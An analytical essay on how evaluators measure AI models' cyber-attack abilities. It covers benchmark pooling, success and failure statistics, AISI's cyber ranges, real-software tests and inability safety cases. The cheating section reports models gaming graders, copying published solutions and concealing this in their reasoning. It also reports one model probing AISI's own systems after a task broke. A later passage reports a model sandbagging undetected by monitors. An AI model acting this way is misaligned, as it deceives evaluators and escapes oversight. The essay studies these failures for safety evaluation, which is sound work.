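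The choice of benchmarks can greatly affect how capable a model appears. On benchmarks that DeepSeek selected, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about as capable overall as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. On CAISI's benchmarks, it looked more like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to suit the result, but another reasonable set might still have given a different lag.

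### Why pooling still helps

Pooling reduces the effect of any one saturated test. In the simplest version of item response theory, the information a task gives about a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. That is 0.25 for a task the model solves half the time and about 0.02 for one it solves 98% of the time, so the easy task counts roughly a thirteenth as much. A model's score therefore depends mainly on tasks near its level. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were nearly tied on Cybench, which would narrow the gap between them in a simple average of benchmark scores. On a pooled scale, ExploitBench and ExploitGym influence that gap much more.

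This protection fails if evaluators are wrong about the highest attainable score. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives a CyberGym score of 84.5% for GLM-5.3, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. If a perfect model could score 95% on CyberGym, as Epoch AI assumes, the near tie is evidence that the two models are about equally good at triggering known flaws. If the real maximum is about 85%, both models have reached it, and their scores are weak evidence of how capable either one is.

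In Ho and colleagues' data, the pooled score accounted for 85% of the variation in models' time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks with enough data. There were exceptions. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. Most of the benchmarks were outside security, so a single score might capture hacking skills better or worse than it captures the skills they tested.

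Pooling can't rank models that score near the top of every test in the pool. Epoch AI includes a model in its general index only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each test's range. As with time horizons, a model that rarely fails provides too little information for the fit, and only harder tasks could help.

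## What a success proves

A model's position on a combined scale doesn't show what it could do to a real network. Evaluators learn that from successes against particular targets. After Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 runs in April 2026, AISI wrote that the model was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had gained access. This is a floor claim, and it follows from the three successful runs only if four premises hold:

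1. The success was genuine, meaning that the agent reached the goal through the ability the test was meant to measure.
2. The agent did not already have the answer.
3. The agent started from the position that the evaluators describe.
4. The target resembles the systems that the claim is about.

A mistake about one of these premises, unlike a tight budget or a plain scaffold, usually makes a model look more capable than it is. Anyone checking a floor claim should therefore examine the successful runs most closely.

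### How often the model has to succeed

A single success proves only that the model's chance of success isn't zero. With more runs, evaluators can also put a lower limit on the success rate, p. If all n runs succeed, the limit at 95% confidence is

p ≥ 0.05^(1/n)

because a model with a lower rate would succeed n times in a row less than 5% of the time. A similar calculation works when some runs fail. Both assume that the runs are independent.

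| Result | Successes | Lower limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 on "The Last Ones" | 1 of 10 | 0.5% |
| Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", earlier version | 3 of 10 | 9% |
| GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 76% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 78% |

All four results support floor claims, but the claims differ greatly in strength. Kimi K3's ten runs are compatible with a success rate so low that an attacker would need about 135 attempts for an even chance of success. GPT-6.2 Astra probably succeeds at least three times in four under the conditions AISI used. Both models "can" complete their range, so a floor claim is much more informative when it includes the number of successes and attempts.

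### Was the success genuine?

An agent can sometimes obtain a flag without doing the work that the task was supposed to require. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, defines cheating as using an action outside the task's scope, or one that the rules forbid, to reach the goal by a shortcut. AISI checked runs of five models on its cyber tests. It had not prompted any of them to cheat, but all five tried. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

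| Model | Runs with a cheating attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The true rates may be higher, because AISI used an AI monitor to search the records and the monitor may have missed some attempts. AISI saw no clear trend between a model's capability and how often it cheats, but thinks the way a developer trains the model substantially affects the rate.

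These figures count attempts to cheat, many of which fail. AISI also reads the records of its runs before publishing capability results, and to the best of its knowledge, those results include no successful cheating. The rates show how large the error could be without that check. If every attempt had produced a flag in a run that would otherwise have failed, GPT-5.4's score would be 14.1 points too high and Mythos Preview's 7.8 points too high. Both floors would be wrong, and the comparison would shift by 6.3 points in GPT-5.4's favour.

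A shift of that size could decide a close ranking. On AISI's expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 points, while their overall cheating rates differ by 3.6 points. Unnoticed cheating could in principle have produced the whole lead, although the cheating rates on expert-level tasks may differ from the overall rates.

Cheating had a far larger effect when METR measured GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. METR (2026) normally counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gives a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). If METR counts the attempts as successes, the estimate rises above 270 hours, well beyond what its tasks can measure reliably. Excluding the attempts doesn't help much either, because METR then has no data for several informative long tasks.

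The choice of rule could also reverse a ranking. A model that never cheated and had a horizon of 50 hours would rank well above GPT-5.6 Sol under METR's usual rule and well below it under the other rule. The usual rule is clearly better for a floor claim, because a floor should rest only on successes the evaluator can defend. But it may make a relative claim unfair to the model that cheats more, since that model might have solved some tasks without cheating. Closing the loophole and running the task again would give better evidence for both claims.

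Whether a success counts as genuine also depends on the exact claim. In November 2025, CAISI reported that it had searched its old records for cheating and found that several models had passed tasks in its version of CVE-Bench without exploiting the intended flaw. They had produced the required effect on the server in some other way, which the scoring program couldn't distinguish from the intended exploit. CAISI calls this kind of cheating grader gaming. Those runs show that a model can produce that effect on that server, but not that it can exploit the intended flaw. A defender might care more about the effect than about how the agent produced it.

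An evaluator can't rely on asking the model whether it cheated. In AISI's experiments, models did not consistently admit to cheating, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was not much more help. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 left no reasoning trace in 87% of its cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the cheating in 40%. The best evidence is the record of what the agent did, which takes a long time to read. AISI warns that pressure to publish quickly could leave evaluators too little time to do this, and that more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect.

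In one AISI test, a set-up error made the task impossible. The model persisted and tried to get into AISI's own evaluation systems from outside, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems. If it had worked and nobody had checked, the model would have received credit for an impossible task.

### Was the answer already known?

An agent may follow every rule and still owe its success to someone else's work, which evaluators call contamination. In training-data contamination, the model was trained on the test or its answers. In solution contamination, the agent comes across the answer during the test. CAISI notes that this second kind can happen even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

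CAISI found solution contamination in some of its runs of Cybench, whose challenges come from past competitions with published solutions. GPT-5 used online solutions to solve challenges in three instances and the older o3 in one, but no other model in the review did so. With one run at each of 40 challenges, three such successes would add 7.5 points to a model's score. CAISI describes GPT-5 and o3 as more recent and more capable as agents, so contamination here inflated the scores of models that were already strong.

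Cutting off the internet removes only some of the risk. CAISI also discovered that a file in one Cybench environment accidentally contained the answer and that agents had found it. Guessing was much less of a problem. Every model in the review tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench challenge, but no guess was right.

Contamination narrows a floor claim but doesn't always invalidate it. An agent that copies a flag hasn't demonstrated any hacking ability. An agent that starts from a published description of a flaw may still have to get the software running, find the right part of the code and adapt the attack to the target's defences. Irregular accepts that such tasks measure real offensive work, but points out that a success then reflects both reasoning and recall. It can support the claim that a model can carry out a known attack, which is worrying enough when many systems lack current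 updates, but not that the model would have found the flaw on its own.

### Testing on real systems with FrontierCyber

To measure discovery, evaluators need targets whose flaws nobody has published. OpenAI built a test from flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. Irregular's FrontierCyber goes further by using current products in which the evaluators have planted no flaws and often know of none.

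Three parts of each challenge stay fixed. The environment is the system under attack, such as a phone or a database server. The objective is a security outcome, such as reading a protected file, and the agent proves success by recovering a hidden value that only that outcome reveals. The configuration covers the agent's starting access, tools, information and budget. The agent chooses its own route to the objective. Irregular also places markers that reveal partial progress. For example, an agent that names an app it should not have been able to see has probably found a real weakness, even if it never reaches the objective.

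Because real products change, Irregular records a dated snapshot of the software versions, objectives and scoring rules for each evaluation. Even on the same snapshot, it doesn't treat a June run of one model and a September run of another as comparable. If somebody published a flaw between the two runs, finding it in September would no longer show that the model had discovered it independently.

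Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reported that Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges (10%). When Irregular later tested Sol and GPT-6 Astra on a shared snapshot, Sol solved 34 of 226 (15%) and Astra solved 86 (38%), about two and a half times as many. Comparing Astra's score with Sol's earlier 10% would have wrongly suggested that Astra succeeded almost four times as often.

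The comparison on the shared snapshot is strong evidence that Astra is better at these tasks. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 52 challenges out of 226, even though some of the challenges probably involve related software. The breakdown by predicted difficulty is harder to interpret.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
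| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular assigns these bands before any model attempts the challenges, using features such as how much security research the software has already had, how much access the agent starts with and how many steps an attack would probably need. If the bands predicted difficulty well, success rates should fall from Easy to Hard. Instead, Sol's rate rose slightly, and Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones.

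The gap in difficulty between the Easy and Hard bands also differs between the two models. Astra's odds of success were about 2.7 times as high on Easy challenges as on Hard ones. If each challenge had a single difficulty that applied to both models, Sol's 17% on Hard would imply about 35% on Easy, but Sol scored 14%. Chance could account for part of the discrepancy, especially if the bands are small. Astra may also have a skill that Sol lacks and that matters in many of the Easy challenges.

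Irregular expects some predictions to be wrong, so it revises its difficulty estimates after the runs and judges capability across the whole suite. The doubt about the bands weakens the claim that a model has reached the "Hard" level. It hardly affects floor claims about particular products, because each success is an attack on a named kind of system in a stated configuration. The ranking of the two models doesn't depend on the bands.

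Even when a test uses a current product, the answer may already be partly public. In one challenge, Sol had to run code outside a protected environment. The software's developers had added a fix to their public code 55 minutes before the test began but had not yet released it. Sol found the fix, inferred that the installed version probably still had the flaw, and completed the challenge five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the fix four days later. The run is good evidence that a model can turn a new fix into a working attack before users can install the update. It isn't evidence that Sol could have found the flaw unaided, because the fix was a strong clue.

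Even real software can be an unrealistic target. Astra found a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. A complete attack on an ordinary browser would need a second flaw to escape the sandbox. Astra's attack on a widely used database supports a broader claim because it worked on several release lines, including the latest. Many servers running that software could therefore have been vulnerable to anyone able to connect to them.

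### Where the agents started in Zero Energy

AISI's Zero Energy range has no planted route to the goal. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design without finding a complete route. No solution to the whole range existed for the agents to look up or remember, which removes most of the doubt about whether a success relied on a known answer.

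The simulated company has separate corporate, management and research sections. Its administrators use a dedicated workstation, and signatures or encryption protect its internal traffic. AISI told the agents to take control of the research section and gave them no further guidance.

AISI published the results on December 1, 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Mathur says an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, but its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget. AISI's technical report, as Help Net Security quotes it, describes the agents forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

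The weak point is the agents' starting position. AISI intended them to start outside the protected part of the network and break into the outward-facing machines first. A router configuration error let them reach protected internal services directly from their starting machine. They still had no login credentials, but they could skip one stage of the attack. According to Diario TI, AISI's own review had missed the error.

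AISI now describes the starting point as "assumed compromise", the security term for a test that begins as if an intruder were already inside. The results support the claim that both Astra models can take over the research section of this network from an internal position. They don't show whether either model could have got in from outside, though both may well be able to, given how much they did from inside. Mathur reports that AISI will strengthen the range's isolation and test from both outside and inside the network.

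The same error affects the comparison between models much less. It was a fault in the range, so it presumably gave every model the same head start, and GPT-5.6 Sol still failed. The claim that both Astra models are stronger than Sol from an internal position still stands. For an attack from outside, the ranking could change only if the missing stage suited Sol unusually well or if all three models failed there.

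The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that its findings are a conservative estimate and "a floor, not a ceiling". This is true of the models' ability on the network AISI tested, but not of how an attack on a real company would go. The models had extra access at the start and faced no defenders, both of which made success easier.

### How closely the target resembles a real network

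A simulated network can be easier or harder to attack than a real one. Most discussion of Zero Energy is about features that made the attack easier, but some features of real networks would help an attacker.

| Difference from a typical company network | Likely effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| No security team and no response to the intrusion | Easier |
| One of Windows' main protections for stored credentials switched off | Easier |
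| No software updates from September 2026 onward | Easier |
| Small network | Probably easier, since there is less to search |
| No old or forgotten systems | Harder, since these often provide a way in |
| No real users | Unclear, since users can fall for tricks but also notice problems |
| No cloud services | Unclear |

The absence of defenders is probably the most important difference. An agent that worked for 15 hours on a monitored network would give defenders 15 hours to notice it. Nobody tested how well the models avoid detection on Zero Energy. On Irregular's separate evasion tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%.

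Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Help Net Security adds that he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own. That inference is reasonable if many companies have weaker security than Zero Energy and no one monitoring their networks closely, but it goes beyond the test because it relies on the NCSC's knowledge of the security practices it commonly encounters.

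The claim also has to specify which version of the model it covers. AISI tested both Astra models with their cyber safeguards off, and Diario TI says that the GPT-6.2 Astra runs used a pre-release version. Customers get a model with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to get round those safeguards, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A success with the safeguards off therefore sets a floor for what someone could do after defeating them or stealing the model, but not for what an ordinary subscriber could do.

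### Ranking two models that never fail

Even if GPT-6 Astra's interrupted run on Zero Energy had ended in failure, its 11 of 12 would be far too close to GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 of 12 to rank the two models.

The models differ more clearly in cost. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run cost $429, about 2.6 times the $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Because neither model failed a completed run, the expected cost of a success is the average cost of a run. The two models' costs may still overlap, since about half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs cost more than $168, some possibly as much as GPT-6 Astra's cheaper runs.

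GPT-6.2 Astra was the better choice against this network for an attacker paying OpenAI's public prices. The result doesn't show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a network that GPT-6 Astra couldn't. A model may be cheaper because it makes fewer mistakes on work that both models can do, or because OpenAI charges less per token for it.

The dollar figures are better evidence of how the two models compare than of what an attack costs. The router error made one stage unnecessary and both models skipped it, so $168 is the cost of an attack that starts inside the network. An attack from outside would presumably cost more, but nobody has measured how much more.

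### Discoveries under Project Glasswing

The most realistic target is software that people already use. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May.

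The organisations' own reports are good evidence of a minimum level of capability. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite security researchers, although the model found no entirely new kinds of flaw. The model also found subtle bugs that had survived for years in heavily tested software. Nobody had planted these flaws, and the products were in actual use, so there is little doubt that the targets were realistic.

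The rise in recorded flaws is much weaker evidence that Mythos Preview was better at finding them than older models. The number of flaws found depends on spending as well as skill:

flaws found = money spent × flaws found per dollar

A rise of 262% means about 3.6 times as many flaws. If spending also rose 3.6-fold, the number found per dollar did not change. If spending rose tenfold, that number fell by almost two-thirds, although the easiest flaws may have been found first. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to Glasswing, and OpenAI's Daybreak programme added to the spending. Epoch AI therefore considers it possible that earlier models could have found the same flaws if someone had paid for an equally large search.

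Some evidence supports that possibility. The startup AISLE claims that even small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as examples of Mythos Preview's work. But recognising a flaw can be much easier than finding it in a large program, so AISLE's result doesn't show that a small model would have discovered the same flaws unaided. The weak result on curl, whose code other AI tools had already searched, also fits the idea that earlier models were good at discovery.

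The partners' opinions are mixed on this point. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that Mythos Preview was better than previous models and helped it strengthen well-tested code. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that frontier models, including OpenAI's, had done the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. Its experience shows that these models are useful, but not which is best.

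Epoch AI sees a clearer advantage in the quality of the reports. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms than earlier models and rated the severity of flaws more accurately, partly because it could often build an exploit to check its findings. People therefore need less time to sort through the results, which could make a large practical difference even if the model discovers no more flaws per dollar than its predecessors.

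Finding a flaw is also different from carrying out an attack. Irregular points out that the faulty code may never run in normal use of the product, or that an attacker may be unable to reach it. The flaws recorded during Glasswing therefore support a lower bound on the ability to find flaws, but evidence about attacks has to come from tests with a fixed objective.

A new model's most impressive finds can mislead in the same way if nobody tests an older model for comparison. Irregular's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol uncovered serious, previously unknown flaws in database systems and phones, but GPT-5.5 had also identified the most severe of them. Irregular therefore treated finding those flaws as an ability the previous generation already had. To show that Mythos Preview was better at discovery, someone would have to give it and an older model the same code, budget and amount of human help, before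 the flaws became public.

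## What a failure proves

"Doing Life" is an AISI cyber range with 23 steps and antivirus software on every machine. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to finish it in ten attempts, although three runs reached step 21. It is tempting to conclude that the model can't complete this attack. That would be a ceiling claim, and it follows from the ten failures only if five premises hold:

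1. The tasks cover the capability that the claim is about.
2. The budget was as large as a relevant actor could supply.
3. The elicitation was close to the best that actor could supply.
4. There were enough attempts to catch a rare success.
5. No improvement in the near future will close the gap.

A mistake about any of these makes a model look less capable than it is.

### AISI's template for an inability argument

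Researchers call this kind of reasoning an inability argument: a system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketched one in October 2024. The first full version came a month later from AISI and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its subject was hacking. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, start from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and break it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one:

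1. Separate conventional attacks, which evaluators can test for, from novel ones, which the developer has to watch for after release.
2. Describe the conventional risk as scenarios, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, the model helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. Evaluators need to test only the easiest harmful scenarios.
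3. Choose tasks that stand in for each scenario, such as CTF tasks on finding and exploiting flaws, and set a pass mark by measuring people. In the example, a non-expert with the model must not perform as well as someone at apprentice level.
4. Run the tasks in every relevant set-up, such as an agent working alone or a person using a chatbot.
5. Show that the tests did not underestimate the model, either because the evaluators did too little or because the model deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging.

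The template also lists defeaters, or reasons a claim might fail. For example, commercial pressure may lead a developer to choose tasks its model does badly on. AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* explains that evaluators already make inability arguments implicitly whenever they treat capability tests as evidence of safety. Writing these arguments out makes it easier to see where people disagree.

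Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that they treat their claims as either true or false, without assigning probabilities. This matters because doubts about the individual premises add up. If each of the five premises above independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only 59%.

Google DeepMind researchers adopted inability arguments for misuse and misaligned AI in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extended them to manipulation and added an indirect version, in which the model lacks a skill that the harm requires, such as strategic planning.

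The most thorough criticism addresses a related argument by Google DeepMind, that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on that argument. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) reports moderate support for the claim that the model did not reliably show these abilities on the tests, but only weak support for the claim that it would lack them in use. It also concludes that behavioural tests of a black-box model can't by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment.

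Their review didn't cover hacking, but a failed CTF task leaves the same gap between test and use. AISI had already limited the template's scope in 2024. It considered the argument good for low-capability systems and warned that confidence should fall as results approach a threshold.

### Objections to the premises

An attacker may succeed by a route that none of the tasks include. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) also notes that an AI may use strategies that no human would, so comparing it with human skill could understate the risk. The template's argument is that a model that fails the easiest harmful scenarios is unlikely to manage harder ones. This holds only if the same tasks are difficult for models and people, but GPT-6 Astra solved a larger share of FrontierCyber's "Hard" challenges than of its "Medium" ones. The argument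 is more convincing when a model fails at a step that every known route requires.

The budget premise is vulnerable because some attackers can outspend any evaluator. AISI found that the latest models scored even higher on its narrow tasks with budgets of 100 million tokens or more. An evaluator can address this by specifying an attacker and testing up to that attacker's budget. This is practical if the attacker is an amateur with a few hundred dollars, but for a state agency, the evaluator has to argue that spending beyond the tested budget wouldn't help.

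Evaluators cannot prove that they have found the best way to elicit a model's capabilities. Goemans and colleagues propose matching the effort to the attacker, so that a scenario about novices needs less work than one about experts. For the most capable attackers, evaluators should keep improving prompts, tools and training until further work yields little. Even then, a state may be able to train a model on a private collection of security flaws that evaluators cannot see.

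Sandbagging is harder to rule out than it was in 2024, when Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform without the company's monitors detecting it. The tests pushed the model to evade the monitors, so they show that it can do this, not that it usually does. Evaluators can train a model on successful solutions, which may bring out a hidden ability, or look for scores that are unexpectedly below the trend for similar models. They can also test for sandbagging directly. When Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions wrongly, the model's accuracy did not drop.

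The last premise fails if somebody improves the agent after the test. This can take little compute. The self-training that Wei and colleagues tried took 7.1 hours on one GPU, including the final test. Tools, memory and accumulated context can also add abilities that the tested model lacked. A developer can put an expiry date on the claim and repeat the tests, but that helps little once the weights are public, because an inability argument for an open-weight model has to cover years of improvements by other people.

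### What ten failures rule out

The premise about attempts is the only one that evaluators can check with a formula. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, n attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the rate at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For GPT-5.6 Sol's ten failures on "Doing Life", the limit is 26%. The true success rate may be far lower, even zero, but ten runs can't show that. The table gives the limit for other numbers of failures and what each limit would mean for an attacker who makes ten attempts.

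| Failures, with no success | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of success in ten attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | Over 99% |
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 26% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |

After ten failures, the evaluator can't exclude a 95% chance that an attacker with ten attempts would succeed. To exclude a better-than-even chance for an attacker with k attempts, the evaluator needs about

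n = k × ln(0.05) / ln(0.5) ≈ 4.3k

failures without a success. For an attacker with ten attempts, that is 44 failed runs.

The limit applies only to the protocol tested. No model has finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so if AISI had stopped its ten runs of the newer Mythos Preview at 10 million, all ten would have failed, giving an upper limit of 26% on the model's success rate. With 100 million tokens, the same model finished in 6 of 10 runs, which puts its success rate at 30% or more with 95% confidence, so the 26% limit would have held only for the smaller budget.

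The limit also doesn't carry over to similar targets. GPT-5.6 Sol finished "The Last Ones" in 7 of 10 attempts but never finished "Doing Life", which AISI considers about as difficult overall. Chance is unlikely to explain that difference, so the antivirus software or some other feature of "Doing Life" probably stopped the model.

The formula also ignores how far each run got. Ten runs that stall at step 2 give the same 26% as ten in which three reach step 21. In the second case, a small improvement to the scaffold might be enough to complete the attack, so the failures are weaker evidence of inability.

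The upper limit on the success rate is too low when attempts aren't independent. If a broken tool caused all ten failures, the evaluator has learned little more than from one failed run, which leaves an upper limit of 95%. Pooled runs from different tasks limit only the average success rate. A hundred failures over 20 tasks, with five runs each, give an upper limit of 3% for the average but 45% for any single task.

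### OpenAI's Critical threshold

Laboratories rely on these arguments when they decide whether a model has crossed a risk threshold. The top level of OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity is called Critical, and a model reaches it by meeting either of two conditions:

- It can "identify and develop functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels", and do so in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's developers don't yet know about.
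- It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when it has "only a high level desired goal".

OpenAI can rule a model in with one sound lower bound on its capability that meets either condition, but to rule it out, OpenAI needs an upper bound below both.

OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol to be below Critical. The OpenAI system card says that the model could find flaws and pieces of exploits but could not, in testing, carry out complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Irregular, which tested the model without the cyber safeguards used for customers, also saw clear limitations against hardened targets and on long tasks. OpenAI separately tested GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version specialised for security work, and again found it below Critical, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).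 Testing it separately was sensible because specialised training can raise a model's ceiling.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had not yet established that the model met either condition, but it tightened security and paused internal work with Astra that didn't comply. It acted as soon as its inability argument failed, without waiting for proof of danger. On September 1, it announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold.

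The best evidence for that decision came from expert-led tests on widely used, hardened software. OpenAI gave Astra the source code, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies of the agent that work on parts of a task). Experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI reports that Astra produced a working attack on a browser after 29 hours. The experts found that the browser build it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user account within 12 hours.

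If OpenAI had stopped the browser test after 24 hours, it would have recorded a failure. An earlier model that OpenAI ruled out may also have failed because its test ended too soon. GPT-5.6 Sol's later failures on Zero Energy fit its lower rating, but they don't show what it could do on a browser with 41 hours and 64 subagents.

Astra's successes firmly establish a minimum capability against the two systems tested. But the first condition requires "many" hardened systems, which OpenAI had to infer from a small number of successes. Irregular's tests give some reason to doubt that inference, since Astra had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the "Elite" challenges. Those failures came under a different protocol, without public internet access, and don't disprove the successes, but they suggest that some hardened systems may still be beyond Astra. OpenAI's decision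 was still reasonable because the browser and the operating system are very different targets, and wrongly leaving out safeguards could do much more harm than adding them too early.

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how many systems count as "many" or how much an attacker may spend. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) argues that thresholds should be quantitative, and that many current ones rely only on capability benchmarks or narrow scenarios. Its survey includes a more specific example from Magic, an AI company, one of whose conditions is that a malicious actor with three months, $1 million of computing and the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

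A threshold like Magic's specifies whose ceiling evaluators should estimate, but they can learn little about that ceiling by counting failures. At AISI's price of $85 for a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6, an attacker with $1 million could buy about 11,800 runs. To rule out a better-than-even chance that such an attacker would succeed, evaluators would need about 51,000 failed runs, which would cost $4.3 million. They therefore need a way to estimate the ceiling without trying everything an attacker could.

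### Safety margins

The simplest method is to set the threshold for treating a model as dangerous below the score that would worry the evaluator. Goemans and colleagues recommend such conservative thresholds to guard against elicitation methods that evaluators have missed. The margin has to cover everything that could raise the score before the next test.

Suppose a model scores 20% with 50 million tokens and gains 5 points with each doubling of the budget. The attacker can spend eight times as much, which is three doublings and adds 15 points. The evaluator allows 20 points for better elicitation and 10 for new scaffolds over the next six months:

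20 + 15 + 20 + 10 = 65%

If the danger level is 60%, the evaluator can't rule the model out, even though its score is only a third of that level. (The gains may overlap, in which case the total is too high.)

Past experiments offer some guidance on how large the margin should be, but their results vary widely. Naptime raised GPT-4 Turbo's score by 23 points in one comparison, while Palisade Research's changes raised GPT-4o's by about 45. A 20-point margin would have been slightly too small in the first case and far too small in the second. A 45-point margin would be safer, but it would put many harmless models under strict safeguards.

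Google DeepMind also uses margins to cover future models. It sets alert thresholds below its critical levels. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level either. Barrett and colleagues object that the developer is meanwhile working to add some of the abilities whose absence the safety argument depends on. Their objection seems right when progress is fast. In August 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had placed below Critical, and on September 1 it designated Astra as Critical. A margin wide enough to cover that jump might have made the earlier model's rating meaningless. It is safer to use margins for improvements to an existing model and to test each new model separately.

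### Curves that have levelled off

If a model's score stops rising as its token budget grows, an evaluator has some reason to think that an even larger budget wouldn't help. Evaluators can't yet use this method on AISI's main hacking tests, because all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues studied were still improving on the CTF tasks at 50 million tokens.

When a curve does flatten, the test protocol may be the cause. On the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam, the curve for Anthropic's Opus 4 levelled off when nobody told the model whether its answers were correct. With that feedback, the curve was still rising at the largest budget. An evaluator who saw only the first curve could have mistaken the effect of missing feedback for the limit of the model's ability.

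How runs end helps show what a plateau means. Without feedback, 92–100% of runs on FrontierMath, HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept submitting equivalent answers. More tokens alone would probably have done little for those runs, though a scaffold that pushed the model to try something different might have helped. On TerminalBench, about a third of runs used up their budget, so more tokens might have helped them. Evaluators who claim a plateau is a ceiling should report why the runs stopped and show that the plateau remains after they change the scaffold.

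### Minimum informative budgets

AISI is trying to turn the search for a plateau into a standard test, to distinguish a weak model from one that ran out of tokens. A "minimum informative budget" would be large enough that more tokens no longer expand the set of tasks a model can solve.

Suppose a model can solve 40 of 71 tasks with 12.5 million tokens, 46 with 25 million, and 47 with either 50 million or 100 million. A failure at 50 million tokens would then be informative for this model on these tasks, because doubling the budget doesn't increase the number it can solve. That number is a better guide here than the average score, which can keep rising simply because the model solves the same tasks more often.

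The result depends, however, on how many tokens the different tasks need. If some need about 20 million, others need 200 million and none fall between, reach will look flat at 50 million and grow again only at a larger budget. The 50 million budget could then appear sufficient when it isn't.

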